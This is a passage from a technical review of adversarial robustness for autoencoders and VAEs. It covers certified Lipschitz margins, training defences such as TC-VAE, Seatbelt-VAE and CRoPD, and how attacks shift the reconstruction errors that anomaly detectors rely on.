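Markov's inequality uses only the average, so this bound falls slowly as r grows. The second bound in the theorem also uses the shape of the normal distribution. The distance between the latents is at most the shift in μ plus the length of the random part, so a change above r requires a random part longer than r/L_D − L_μ‖δ‖. Dividing each coordinate of the random part by its standard deviation gives independent standard normal numbers. The sum of the squares of d such numbers follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. If L_μ‖δ‖ is below r/L_D, the probability of a change above r is therefore at most the probability that a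 chi-squared variable exceeds

u = (r/L_D − L_μ‖δ‖)² / (L_σ‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)².

This probability falls roughly exponentially for large u. Barrett and colleagues replace it with a known closed-form upper bound, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two results.

### From a probability to a margin

To get a margin at x, Barrett and colleagues look for the largest perturbation that keeps the probability of failure at or below 1 − ε. With t for ‖δ‖ and s for ‖σ(x)‖, the Markov bound reaches that level when

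(L_μ² + L_σ²)t² + 4L_σ · s · t + 4s² − (1 − ε)(r/L_D)² = 0.

The larger solution, if positive, is a certified margin. The formula printed in their Lemma 2 appears to lack a square, because it has 4s where this equation has 4s². With r = 8, ε = 0.5, s = 0.1 and all three constants equal to 5, the equation gives a margin of 0.14 and the printed formula gives 0.11. With constants of 10, the equation gives 0.03 and the printed formula has no real solution. The printed formula understates the margin when s is below 1 and overstates it when s is above 1.

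This margin depends on x through σ(x). Their Theorem 3 removes the dependence by fixing σ for all inputs, so that L_σ is zero and s is a constant. The equation then has the solution

m₁ = √((1 − ε)(r/L_D)² − 4s²) / L_μ.

The chi-squared bound gives a second margin, m₂, which is computed numerically. The guarantee is the larger of the two margins. It holds for every input, and the designer can choose every quantity in it before training.

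This example uses r = 8, ε = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, with both constants equal to M. For M = 5, r/L_D is 1.6. Half its square is 1.28, and subtracting 4 × 0.01 leaves 1.24. Dividing the square root of 1.24 by 5 gives 0.22. The table also gives m₂ for a latent vector of ten numbers and the bound r/M² for a VAE that decodes μ without noise.

| M | m₁ | m₂ | Noise-free bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
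| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Most of the gap between m₁ and the noise-free bound comes from Markov's inequality, which multiplies the margin by √(1 − ε), or 0.71. The noise reduces the margin very little here.

These guarantees are weak in practice. On an MNIST digit, a perturbation of norm 0.22 is a root-mean-square change of 0.008 per pixel, about two of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. A norm of 0.05 is about half a level. The tolerance of r = 8 is large by comparison, equivalent to turning 64 black pixels white. The attacks in Barrett and colleagues' first figure have norms of up to 3, about 13 times the certified margin for M = 5 and 57 times the one for M = 10. The constrained VAE in that figure reconstructs the attacked digits much better than a standard VAE does, but these certificates don't cover attacks of that size.

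With ε = 0.5, almost half of the reconstructions may still change by more than r. In that case, an attacker who can submit the same image several times would need only a few attempts to cause such a change. With ε = 0.99 and M = 5, m₁ has no solution, but m₂, which comes from the chi-squared bound, still gives a margin of 0.13. With M = 10, neither bound gives a guarantee for ε = 0.99.

Increasing the noise σ has opposite effects on the margin in the two papers' formulas. It raises the margin in Camuto and colleagues' formula if p stays the same, because a given shift of μ is smaller relative to the noise. It lowers the margin in Barrett and colleagues' formula, because L_D already limits the effect of the shift and noise only pushes the two latents further apart. The results are compatible, since more noise also makes clean reconstructions vary more and so eventually lowers p.

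### Building a network with a chosen constant

The guarantee requires upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants. The product of the layer norms gives such a bound, but in an ordinary network it is usually far too large to be useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore use a three-part design by Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) that fixes each layer's Lipschitz constant.

The first is Björck orthonormalisation, which pushes all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix W towards 1. In its simplest form, it repeats the step

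W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

where I is the identity matrix. Each step changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the values are 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The network applies these steps on every forward pass, and training differentiates through them. Barrett and colleagues used 3 steps for most of the training and 50 at the end. If the singular values start at 2 or less, a single step already brings them all to 1 or below. Stopping early therefore costs the network some flexibility but does not invalidate the certificate.

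The second component is the activation function GroupSort, which splits a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group in ascending order. With groups of two, (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient, whereas ReLU removes part of the gradient wherever a unit is inactive. For example, a network with GroupSort can compute |x| using two matrices of norm 1. The first maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (−|x|, |x|)/√2, and the second, (−1, 1)/√2, returns |x|. With ReLU and the same limit on the norms, the two-unit network for |x| from the discussion of layer products can return only |x|/2.

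The third is scaling. If each of L layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1, multiplying each layer's output by M^(1/L) gives the whole network a constant of at most M. With three layers and M = 10, each layer's output is multiplied by about 2.15.

There are now many alternatives to Björck's method. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods into three families. The first adds a penalty to the training loss for weight matrices that are far from orthogonal, which brings the Lipschitz constants close to 1 without enforcing this exactly. The second, which includes Björck's method, computes each constrained matrix from unconstrained parameters. The third uses an optimiser that moves only among orthogonal matrices. The first two overlap, because a gradient descent step on the usual penalty, with the right step size, is exactly the Björck step shown above.

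### Experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST

Barrett and colleagues trained VAEs with ten latent dimensions on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The decoder and the networks for the encoder's mean and spread each had three fully connected layers, with 512 units in the hidden layers. They did all the training on a 2017 laptop.

To estimate the true margin at an image, they started with a large budget and ran maximum-damage attacks from several random starting points. They sampled reconstructions for each attack and counted how often the change stayed within r. They then lowered the budget until every attack left the change within r more often than ε required. Margins estimated from attacks tend to be too high, and all the estimates were above the certified margins, as they should be. This check could have exposed a mistake in the theory or code, but it doesn't confirm the proof.

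On MNIST, the constrained VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE, and the margins grew as M fell. Changing ‖σ‖ had much less effect than changing M. The constrained models used GroupSort and the standard ones ReLU, so the models differed in activation function as well as in the constraint. Weak gradients are unlikely to explain the constrained models' advantage, because Björck's method removes the small nonzero singular values that can weaken an attack.

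As M fell, the estimated robustness margins rose but the reconstructions became less accurate. Barrett and colleagues put the useful range of M at about five to ten. Below five the reconstructions were too inaccurate, and above ten the models were about as robust as standard VAEs.

The combination of the decoder's output layer and the KL term is a more likely cause of this loss than the need for accuracy, which cannot explain it alone because M = 5 still allows a total constant of 25. The decoder ends in a sigmoid, which needs an input of 3 to output 0.95 and −3 to output 0.05. Suppose two digits differ in 100 pixels, each nearly white in one and nearly black in the other. The inputs to the sigmoid must then differ by 6 × √100 = 60, so a decoder with M = 5 needs latents at least 12 apart. If the two means lie on opposite sides of the origin, each 6 away from it, each adds 18 to the KL term.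 The model therefore either incurs this penalty or produces greyer pictures.

Barrett and colleagues' plots of the latents fit this explanation. The constrained VAEs spread their encodings much more widely than a standard VAE, which kept them close to the prior. Random draws from the prior therefore mostly miss the region that their decoders have learned, which harms image generation. Increasing the weight of the KL term reduced the spread.

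### Why the certified margins are so small

Barrett and colleagues accept that their bounds may often be loose and suggest that this is perhaps unavoidable for guarantees set before training, but they could avoid some of the looseness by using a tighter Lipschitz constant for the sigmoid. They use 1, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. If their decoders follow the printed algorithm, the decoders' true Lipschitz constant is at most M/4. Using that value in Theorem 3 raises m₁ from 0.22 to 0.90 for M = 5 and from 0.05 to 0.23 for M = 10, without any change to the models.

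The proof also weakens the guarantee by overestimating the noise. With a fixed σ, the variances of the two draws add up to 2‖σ‖², but the proof uses 4‖σ‖². For M = 12 and ‖σ‖ = 0.25, both among the tested values, this makes the expression under the root in m₁ negative, so m₁ gives no guarantee. With ten latent dimensions, m₂ gives none either. The exact variance would give a margin of 0.026.

Other limits are harder to remove. The bound holds for every input, including images that look like static, and it assumes the worst case, in which the encoder and decoder stretch the same latent direction most. Even a perfect method could not certify a margin much greater than r, because an accurate autoencoder has a Lipschitz constant of about 1 or more. For classifiers, Brau and colleagues describe a certified margin equal to the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2 times the Lipschitz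 constant, and training can widen that gap while the constant stays at 1. Training cannot increase an autoencoder's r in the same way, because r is fixed by how much damage its users can accept.

The L2 norm is a further limitation, because changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.05 gives a perturbation of norm 1.4, well beyond any of these margins. Larger images do not necessarily make this worse. If the constants stay the same and r grows with the image to allow the same change per pixel, the noise-free bound also covers the same change per pixel. But a fully connected first layer with 512 units would need about 100 million weights for a 256 by 256 colour image, so larger models need other kinds of layers.

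### Checking a trained autoencoder with a solver

*Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (Böing, Roy and colleagues, 2020) introduces QUGA, a method that checks an autoencoder after training without constraining the network. QUGA finds the largest reconstruction error that the autoencoder makes anywhere in a region chosen by the user, such as a box around typical data, including on inputs that are not in any dataset.

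QUGA translates the network into a logical formula, with one equation for each unit and an if-then-else condition for each ReLU. It adds inequalities that restrict the input to the region and require some output value to differ from the corresponding input value by more than a threshold. The general-purpose solver Z3 then either finds an input that satisfies the formula or proves that none exists. A binary search over the threshold finds the worst error to any desired accuracy.

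For example, take an autoencoder with two inputs that each range from −1 to 1, a single latent h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and outputs (2h, −2h). To show that an output can be wrong by more than 2, the solver can return the input (1, −1), which the network maps to (4, −4), an error of 3 in each value. It can also prove that no error exceeds 4. Testing more thresholds between 2 and 4 brings the search as close as desired to the worst-case error, which is 3.

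Böing and colleagues tested autoencoders with 35 inputs, 5 latent units and 35 outputs on noisy sine curves and on electrocardiograms (heartbeat recordings). They also sampled random points from each region, and the largest error they found was only 60 to 88 per cent of the worst-case error that QUGA reported. A gradient attack would have been a stronger comparison, because random points in 35 dimensions rarely fall near the corners of a box. The solver also helped prove that, in one of four time windows, the autoencoder keeps two types of heartbeat apart for every input in the chosen regions.

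QUGA bounds the reconstruction error, but it could bound the output damage with little change. The clean output Y(x) is fixed for a given image x, so the formula can compare the attacked output with Y(x) instead of with the input. This would give a nearly exact certificate for one image and one L∞ budget, without the looseness that comes from multiplying Lipschitz constants.

Network size limits the method of Böing and colleagues, because the number of possible ReLU patterns doubles with each additional unit. They say that the method, with Z3, cannot handle even MNIST, but they expected solvers built for neural networks to do better. According to Brau and colleagues, however, complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so recent verifiers solve relaxed versions of the problem and can fail to confirm a true guarantee.

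### Towards larger reconstruction models

Some components for larger certified autoencoders exist. Brau and colleagues review several types of convolutional layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, though for classifiers. They know of no transformers with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, which is a problem for masked autoencoders. Diffusion decoders are difficult because they apply a network many times. If each of 100 steps had a constant of 1.05, the composition bound for the whole decoder would be 131.

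A certificate for a system that contains an encoder does not necessarily protect a decoder's reconstructions. *REaaS* (2023) concerns certified defences for classifiers that take their input from a pre-trained encoder. Such a certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, but the latent may still move far without crossing the decision boundary, and a decoder could turn that movement into a different image.

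Randomised smoothing could in principle avoid the need for constrained layers. For classifiers, it adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the predicted labels. For autoencoders, one can average the output pictures instead. If the noise has standard deviation s and every output pixel lies between 0 and 1, each averaged pixel has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/s for any network. The constant for all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit together is at most 28 × 0.4/s, or about 11/s. With s = 0.5 and r = 8, this certifies a margin of about 0.36, slightly above the noise-free bound for M = 5.

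The average is likely to be blurred, and noise with s = 0.5 on each pixel corrupts a digit so heavily that the autoencoder would also have to be a good denoiser. A computer can average only a finite number of pictures, so the guarantee would hold only with high probability. The method also scales poorly with image size. On a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, with the same tolerance per pixel, the margin would still be 0.36, but a perturbation of that norm would be spread over 250 times as many values.

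## Training autoencoders to resist attack

Other defences change the training loss or the training data to make the encoder or decoder less sensitive to changes in its input, but they don't come with a proof of robustness. Researchers instead test them by attacking the trained model. These defences suit ordinary networks better than the hard Lipschitz constraints of Barrett and colleagues, but a model that withstands these attacks may still fail against stronger ones.

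### Penalising the Jacobian

The ancestor of these methods is the contractive autoencoder of *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011), which aimed at better features for classification rather than resistance to attack. Its loss is

‖x − Y(x)‖² + λ‖J_E‖_F²,

where ‖J_E‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian at the training image x.

A linear example shows how penalising the encoder's gain makes reconstruction worse. Suppose the encoder multiplies the data in some direction by e and the decoder, with tied weights, does the same. If the data have variance v in that direction, the average loss is v(1 − e²)² + λe², which is smallest at e² = 1 − λ/(2v), or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 1, the autoencoder reproduces 95 per cent of the signal in a direction with variance 10, half in one with variance 1, and none in one with variance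 0.5 or less. Fine detail in images tends to have low variance, so it disappears first.

Without tied weights, the network can avoid the penalty by rescaling the latent. The penalty also applies only at the training images, so the encoder may be steep a short distance from them.

Sun, Chen and Huang's *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack* restricts the derivative of the reconstruction with respect to the input. Because this derivative is taken across the whole autoencoder, rescaling the latent does not change it. The method is called double backpropagation because one backward pass computes the derivative and a second computes how the weights affect it.

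Penalising the gradient of the reconstruction loss takes little computation, but it doesn't constrain the autoencoder's Jacobian J where the reconstruction is perfect. For the loss ½‖Y(x) − x‖², with the target x held fixed, the gradient is Jᵀ(Y(x) − x), which is zero when Y(x) = x, however large J is. Penalising ‖J‖_F² avoids this problem. Computing all of J takes one backward pass per output pixel, but a single pass gives Jᵀv for a random vector v, and the average squared length of Jᵀv equals ‖J‖_F² if the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

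Sun, Chen and Huang reported greater resistance for VAEs and DRAW on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. They measured resistance with the AUDDC, which gives little information about small perturbations.

### Total correlation and noisier encodings

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, traced the weakness of VAEs to gaps in the latent space. If the encoder adds almost no noise, each training image occupies a tiny region of that space, and training does not constrain the decoder between these regions. The VAE can then work like a lookup table, in which neighbouring latents decode to unrelated images. More noise makes the regions overlap, which forces the decoder to give similar outputs for nearby latents.

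A β-VAE with a large β has noisier encodings, but it also pulls every image's distribution towards the same prior and so erases information about the image. Willetts and colleagues therefore used the TC-VAE. Let q(z) be the mixture of the encoder's distributions for all training images, and let q(z_j) be the distribution of coordinate j in that mixture. The total correlation is

TC = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · q(z₂) · … · q(z_d) ),

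and training adds (β − 1) · TC to the usual VAE loss.

Suppose half the images have latents very close to (1, 1) and the other half very close to (−1, −1). Each coordinate on its own is close to 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the product of the two coordinates' distributions spreads over four corners, including the empty ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The total correlation is log 2, or about 0.69. Training can lower it by moving some images to the empty corners or by widening the noise until the clusters merge.

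But the penalty doesn't require wider noise. Four tight clusters of equal size, one at each corner, have a total correlation of zero despite the wide gaps between them. Willetts and colleagues accept that the penalty doesn't penalise gaps that lie along the axes. Their evidence for extra noise is a plot for CelebA with β = 10, in which the norm of the encoder's σ rose above the level where the β-VAE's levelled off.

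Overlap between the latent distributions of different images blurs the reconstructions. If a latent is equally likely to come from either of two images, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which differs from each by half the distance between them.

Willetts and colleagues first used the targeted latent attack with KL divergence on TC-VAEs trained on simple shapes, chairs and synthetic 3D faces. The attacker's final loss rose with β on all three datasets, though in many cases it fell again when β was very large. Blur alone could produce this result, because a model that outputs only blurred images never comes close to a sharp target. To check for this, they compared the distance between the attacked output and the target with the error in reconstructing the target itself. As β rose, the distance grew faster than the reconstruction error under latent attacks.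 This pattern was much less clear under output attacks, so the evidence for the TC-VAE's robustness comes mainly from latent attacks.

### A hierarchical model that keeps more detail

Willetts and colleagues tried to recover the lost quality by applying the penalty to a hierarchical VAE with latent layers z¹ to z^L. The encoder computes each layer from the image and the layer below. The penalty did not bring the same robustness in the simplest hierarchical design, where the decoder reads only the bottom layer, z¹. They suspected that an attacker only had to control z¹. The decoder in their own model, the Seatbelt-VAE, reads every layer, and the penalty applies only to the top one. For CelebA, the four layers have 256, 128, 64 and 32 numbers from bottom to top, so 448 of the 480 latent numbers can carry detail without the extra penalty.

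As β increases, quality, measured by the VAE's training bound without the penalty, falls more slowly in the Seatbelt-VAE than in the TC-VAE. On CelebA with β = 20, the Seatbelt-VAE's reconstructions kept facial features that the TC-VAE's lost.

Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the reconstructions or the latents and measured their accuracy before and after an attack. The classifiers for reconstructions are convolutional. The table gives both accuracies, with the one before the attack first.

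| Classifier input | VAE | TC-VAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN reconstructions | 0.67 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.36 | 0.67 → 0.41 |
| SVHN latents | 0.72 → 0.15 | 0.69 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 reconstructions | 0.44 → 0.07 | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 latents | 0.57 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.26 | 0.48 → 0.39 |

The accuracy before the attack roughly measures how much information a model keeps. On SVHN, the Seatbelt-VAE kept at least as much as the plain VAE. On CIFAR-10 it did no better than the TC-VAE and lost 9 points on the latents, so the hierarchy did not recover all the information. The attack moved the latent towards an image with a different label but did not use the classifier. An attack that optimised the predicted label directly could reduce the accuracy after the attack further.

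The size of the gain depends on the measure. The latent attack's final loss on chairs and faces was about ten million times as high for the deepest and most heavily penalised Seatbelt-VAE as for the plain VAE, but the negative log-probability of the target under the attacked output was only twice as high. Because the decoder's spread is fixed, this negative log-probability is a multiple of the squared distance to the target plus a constant. The constant is zero or negative here, so the root-mean-square distance to the target rose by at most about 41 per cent. The latent loss is a poor way to compare models, because KL divergence depends on each encoder's spread and the Seatbelt-VAE's loss adds up one divergence per layer.

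Willetts and colleagues adapted the latent attack to their defence by targeting all the layers at once, which was slightly more effective than targeting the top or bottom layer alone. But latent attacks can make a layered model look more robust than it is, as happened with 16-step DRAW. A hierarchy alone doesn't protect a model, since Kuzina and colleagues changed the faces NVAE produced by matching only its top latent groups.

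The Seatbelt-VAE also did better than the other models under Willetts and colleagues' output attack. That attack tries to raise the target's whole VAE training bound, which includes a KL term that pulls the attacked latent towards the prior, a restriction an attacker has no reason to accept. All their attacks aimed at a target, so the maximum damage to a Seatbelt-VAE's output remains unknown.

### Noise as a smoother

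Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, explain why noise alone can smooth a network. When the decoder receives μ + σ ⊙ ε instead of μ, its expected squared error is the squared error of its average output plus the variance of its output under the noise. Training lowers both, and the variance is largest for functions that change quickly.

Take a decoder with one latent number and the output sin(ωz). Averaged over z, the variance of its output is

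½(1 − exp(−ω²σ²)).

With σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.11 for the slow wave ω = 1 and 0.49 for the fast wave ω = 4. With σ = 0.1, it falls to 0.005 and 0.07. Fast waves therefore incur a large penalty when there is more noise, and the decoder learns to leave them out. Camuto and Willetts prove a general version by writing the decoder as a sum of polynomials, in which the penalty on the higher-degree terms grows with higher powers of σ.

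When the latent noise is small and has the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the total variance of the decoder's output is approximately σ²‖J_D‖_F², where J_D is the decoder's Jacobian. Latent noise therefore acts like a contractive penalty on the decoder. Adding noise of standard deviation s to the training images has a similar effect on the encoder. The KL term contains ½‖μ‖², and averaging this over the noise adds about ½s²‖J_μ‖_F², where J_μ is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean μ.

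Camuto and Willetts tested both kinds of noise on fully connected VAEs with 64 latent dimensions, trained on CIFAR-10. They computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants with the layer-wise version of LipSDP.

| Noise level | Decoder bound, by latent noise | Encoder bound, by input noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,790 | 470 |
| 0.5 | 1,910 | 560 |
| Lowest tested | 2,730 | 850 |

The bounds fell by 34 per cent for the decoder and 45 per cent for the encoder, much more than they varied between the three training runs. But the bounds are still far too high to guarantee anything. At a noise level of 0.5, their product is about a million, so a perturbation of norm 0.1 could in principle do damage of 100,000, even though two CIFAR-10 images, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, can be at most 111 apart.

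The theory doesn't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant either. It shows that a function's variance under noise is at most L²‖σ‖², where L is its Lipschitz constant. This gives a lower bound on L, and reducing the variance only lowers that bound. For example, a decoder with a steep step in a region that the noise rarely reaches has a low variance but a huge L. Camuto and Willetts acknowledge that an upper bound would have been a stronger result.

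Rescaling could also explain part of the decoder's improvement. When σ is fixed at a higher value, the encoder can spread its means further apart, which lets the decoder become flatter while the encoder becomes steeper. The KL term penalizes this spread but doesn't rule it out. The table's encoder bounds all come from VAEs with a latent noise of 0.5, so they cannot show whether the encoder became steeper as the latent noise rose.

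An attack on the output avoids this problem. Camuto and Willetts ran a maximum-damage attack on 25 CIFAR-10 images and found that both kinds of noise reduced the average damage, though they note that the error bands overlapped. They measured damage as the change in an image's log-probability divided by its log-probability without an attack, which can favour a worse model. A fall from −100 to −200 counts as 100 per cent, but an equal fall from −400 to −500 counts as only 25 per cent.

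This penalty visibly degrades reconstructions, much as the other penalties do. When Camuto and Willetts raised σ from 1 to 2 on CelebA, reconstructions lost medium and fine detail and became more alike.

### Smooth encoders and self-consistency

Random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction. Cemgil and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, instead perturb each training image deliberately and penalise the change in its latent distribution. In outline, the added term is

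λ · max W²(q(z|x + δ), q(z|x)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ c,

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for x and W is the Wasserstein distance. If σ stays the same, W² is the squared shift in the mean. Unlike the contractive penalty, this term covers a whole ball around each training image. It leaves the decoder alone, so a small remaining shift in the latent can still cause large damage if the decoder is steep in that direction. Cemgil and colleagues tested the method by classifying the attacked latents, which does not measure damage to the reconstruction.

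A second paper by Cemgil and colleagues (2020), *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, observes that a VAE's encoder often fails to recover the latent from which the decoder generated a picture. They train the VAE for self-consistency by decoding a latent z, encoding the result and penalising the difference from z. The method needs no adversarial search, and it can be applied to a trained VAE without the original data, because the decoder supplies the pictures.

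If an autoencoder without sampling noise satisfies E(D(z)) = z for every z, then

Y(Y(x)) = D(E(D(E(x)))) = D(E(x)) = Y(x).

Reconstructing a picture twice has the same effect as reconstructing it once, so Y is a projection onto the set of pictures that the decoder can produce. The decoder also maps different latents to different pictures, because D(z) and D(z′) must be at least ‖z − z′‖/L_E apart. If the decoder also has a finite Lipschitz constant, it is bi-Lipschitz, meaning it neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor.

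A projection can still amplify a perturbation. The autoencoder in the earlier example reconstructs its data perfectly and is perfectly self-consistent, but it multiplies changes in an unused third input by 50. Self-consistency constrains the encoder only on images that the decoder can produce, and an attacker can use other images. Even so, Cemgil and colleagues found that self-consistency made latents more robust in practice on CelebA and a coloured version of MNIST. Here too, an attack on the output would be a useful further test.

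### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the model at every step of training and teaches it to give the right output anyway. For an autoencoder, a natural version minimises the average of

max ‖Y(x + δ) − x‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ c.

The target is the clean image, so the autoencoder learns to remove the perturbation. The inner maximum comes from the gradient ascent described earlier, and each ascent step needs a forward and a backward pass, which can make training much slower. Adversarial training of a common image classifier on CIFAR-10 can take more than 20 hours on one processor, compared with about an hour for clean training.

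How much adversarial training lowers reconstruction quality depends on how much the attacker may change the input. Suppose a linear autoencoder multiplies a pixel by g, the pixel is always a or −a, and the attacker may change it by up to c. For g between 0 and 1, the worst error is (1 − g)a + gc, and adversarial training chooses g to minimize it. If a is greater than c, the best choice is g = 1, which keeps the pixel. If a is smaller than c, the attacker can flip the pixel's sign, and the best choice is g = 0, which erases the pixel.

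The method protects only against perturbations that resemble those found during training. If the search for those perturbations is weak, the autoencoder may learn to resist the ones it finds but remain vulnerable to stronger attacks, such as the later ones that reward changes in intermediate layers.

A robust reconstruction is also not enough to protect a classifier that uses it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* with an autoencoder that copies its input. The autoencoder passes on a small perturbation unchanged, so its reconstruction stays close to the clean image, but a fragile classifier can still mislabel the reconstruction.

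### A robust autoencoder in front of a frozen model

Liu and colleagues wanted to protect a large pretrained image model without retraining it. Their method, CRoPD, places a small autoencoder in front of the frozen model and trains only the autoencoder and a final classification layer. The autoencoder is a masked autoencoder that always hides half of the patches. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss uses cosine similarity to make the latents of a clean image and its attacked version point in the same direction and those of different images point in different directions.

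Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. It states that an attack can raise the classification loss by at most

K · √(2 − 2τ(ln(N + 1) − L_con)).

L_con is the contrastive loss, N is the number of other images in the comparison, and τ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. K is the Lipschitz constant of the classification loss with respect to the latent.

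This bound fails under the rescaling test. Multiplying the latent by 100 and adjusting the decoder to match divides both K and the bound by 100, but leaves the cosines, L_con and the effect of every attack unchanged. With a large enough factor, the bound would fall below the harm that a real attack causes. The proof assumes that all latents have length 1, a condition missing from the theorem. In the experiments, the contrastive loss acts on a 128-number summary of the latent, not on the full latent that the decoder receives. For CIFAR-10, the patch and layer sizes imply that the full latent has about 25,000 numbers, so it can change in many ways that the summary does not capture.

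The constant K is also assumed rather than measured, and Liu and colleagues report no Lipschitz constant for any part of the system. To bound the decoder, they assume that the encoder never shrinks the distance between two images by more than a fixed factor. An encoder that sees only the visible patches breaks this assumption, because it gives the same latent to two images that differ only in the hidden patches. Their formula for K also omits the frozen model's sensitivity to changes in its input image, although this sensitivity is the reason for the defence. The theorem motivates the contrastive loss, but the evidence for CRoPD has to come from the experiments.

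The table shows classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. PGD is projected gradient ascent, and the number after it is the number of steps. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks. ARAE is an adversarially trained autoencoder that Salehi and others designed for novelty detection.

| In front of the frozen model | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
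|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 90.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| ARAE | 88.0 | 18.4 | 7.7 | 13.4 |
| CRoPD | 79.3 | 48.0 | 40.3 | 66.1 |

CRoPD gave by far the best protection here but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. The PGD attacks were adaptive, because they computed gradients through the autoencoder, the frozen model and the classification layer together. But the attacks seem not to have found the worst perturbations. AutoAttack left 66 per cent of the images correctly classified and the simpler PGD-20 left only 40 per cent, so AutoAttack must have missed many perturbations that PGD-20 found. Going from 10 to 20 steps also lowered accuracy by 8 points for CRoPD, and from 93 to 68 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder on SVHN. More steps and several random starts could lower accuracy further.

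The advantage was smaller on other datasets. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, CRoPD and ARAE were almost level under PGD-20, at 54.8 and 53.7 per cent, but CRoPD's clean accuracy was 9 points lower. On CIFAR-100, CRoPD was ahead under PGD-20, at 56.6 per cent against 47.9, but behind under AutoAttack, at 18.3 against 23.5. ARAE was therefore the stronger defence on CIFAR-100 against an attacker who can choose the more effective of the two attacks.

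CRoPD also needs a lot of data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, its accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 40 per cent to 8. Its main practical advantage is speed. On CIFAR-100, training the autoencoder and the classification layer took about 8 hours, while adversarially training the large model took nearly 20.

All these attacks tried to change the classifier's label, and none targeted the reconstruction itself. Liu and colleagues note that ARAE's reconstructions are sharper than CRoPD's, but they give no reconstruction errors. Their results therefore support using CRoPD as a filter for a classifier, but do not show how much an attacker could change CRoPD's reconstructions.

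## Attacks on reconstruction models in use: detectors, compression and image generators

An attacker's aim depends on what people use the reconstruction for. An attacker targeting a detector wants to change the reconstruction error and may not care what the output looks like. One targeting a compression system may want to ruin the picture, or only to make the file very large. With image generators, the attacker is often a photograph's owner, who adds the perturbation to stop others from editing it.

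### How far an attack can move the reconstruction error

An anomaly detector built on an autoencoder raises an alarm when the reconstruction error e(x) = ‖x − Y(x)‖ exceeds a threshold τ. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole autoencoder Y. By the triangle inequality,

|e(x + δ) − e(x)| ≤ ‖(x + δ − Y(x + δ)) − (x − Y(x))‖

  = ‖δ − (Y(x + δ) − Y(x))‖

  ≤ (1 + L)‖δ‖.

The error compares the input with the output, so the 1 comes from the change in the input and the L from the change in the output. The bound certifies that the detector's decision cannot change unless the perturbation has a norm of at least |e(x) − τ|/(1 + L). If an anomaly has an error of 5, the threshold is 2 and L is 2, hiding it takes a perturbation of norm 1 or more. Training can enlarge this certificate by widening the gap between the errors of normal and anomalous inputs, but it cannot raise the tolerance r in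 the certificates for reconstructions.

The bound is often loose because it allows the input and output to move in opposite directions. In an accurate autoencoder, the output follows the input, so the two changes partly cancel. If an ideal autoencoder returns the nearest data point, the reconstruction error e(x) is the distance from x to the data, and moving x by ‖δ‖ cannot change that distance by more than ‖δ‖. This holds even for data on a circle, where the nearest-point projection is infinitely steep at the centre. A tiny perturbation near the centre can send the output to the opposite side of the circle while barely changing the reconstruction error. An autoencoder can therefore be a robust detector even if small perturbations greatly change the images it produces. Robustness alone does not make a detector useful, because an autoencoder that copies every input has zero error under any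 attack but cannot detect anything.

### Hiding an anomaly and raising a false alarm

To raise a false alarm, an attacker only has to add something that the autoencoder cannot reproduce, and random noise is often enough. A linear autoencoder that projects 784 pixels onto 20 directions removes about 97 per cent of the squared length of random noise. Adding noise of norm 1 to a perfectly reconstructed digit therefore raises the error from 0 to about 0.99, close to the maximum for a perturbation of that norm. Hiding an anomaly from the same autoencoder is much harder, because the attacker must find an input close to the anomaly that the autoencoder copies well. If the anomaly lies at distance 5 from the data and the detection threshold is 2, the attacker needs a perturbation of norm 3 directly towards the data, which removes most of the anomaly.

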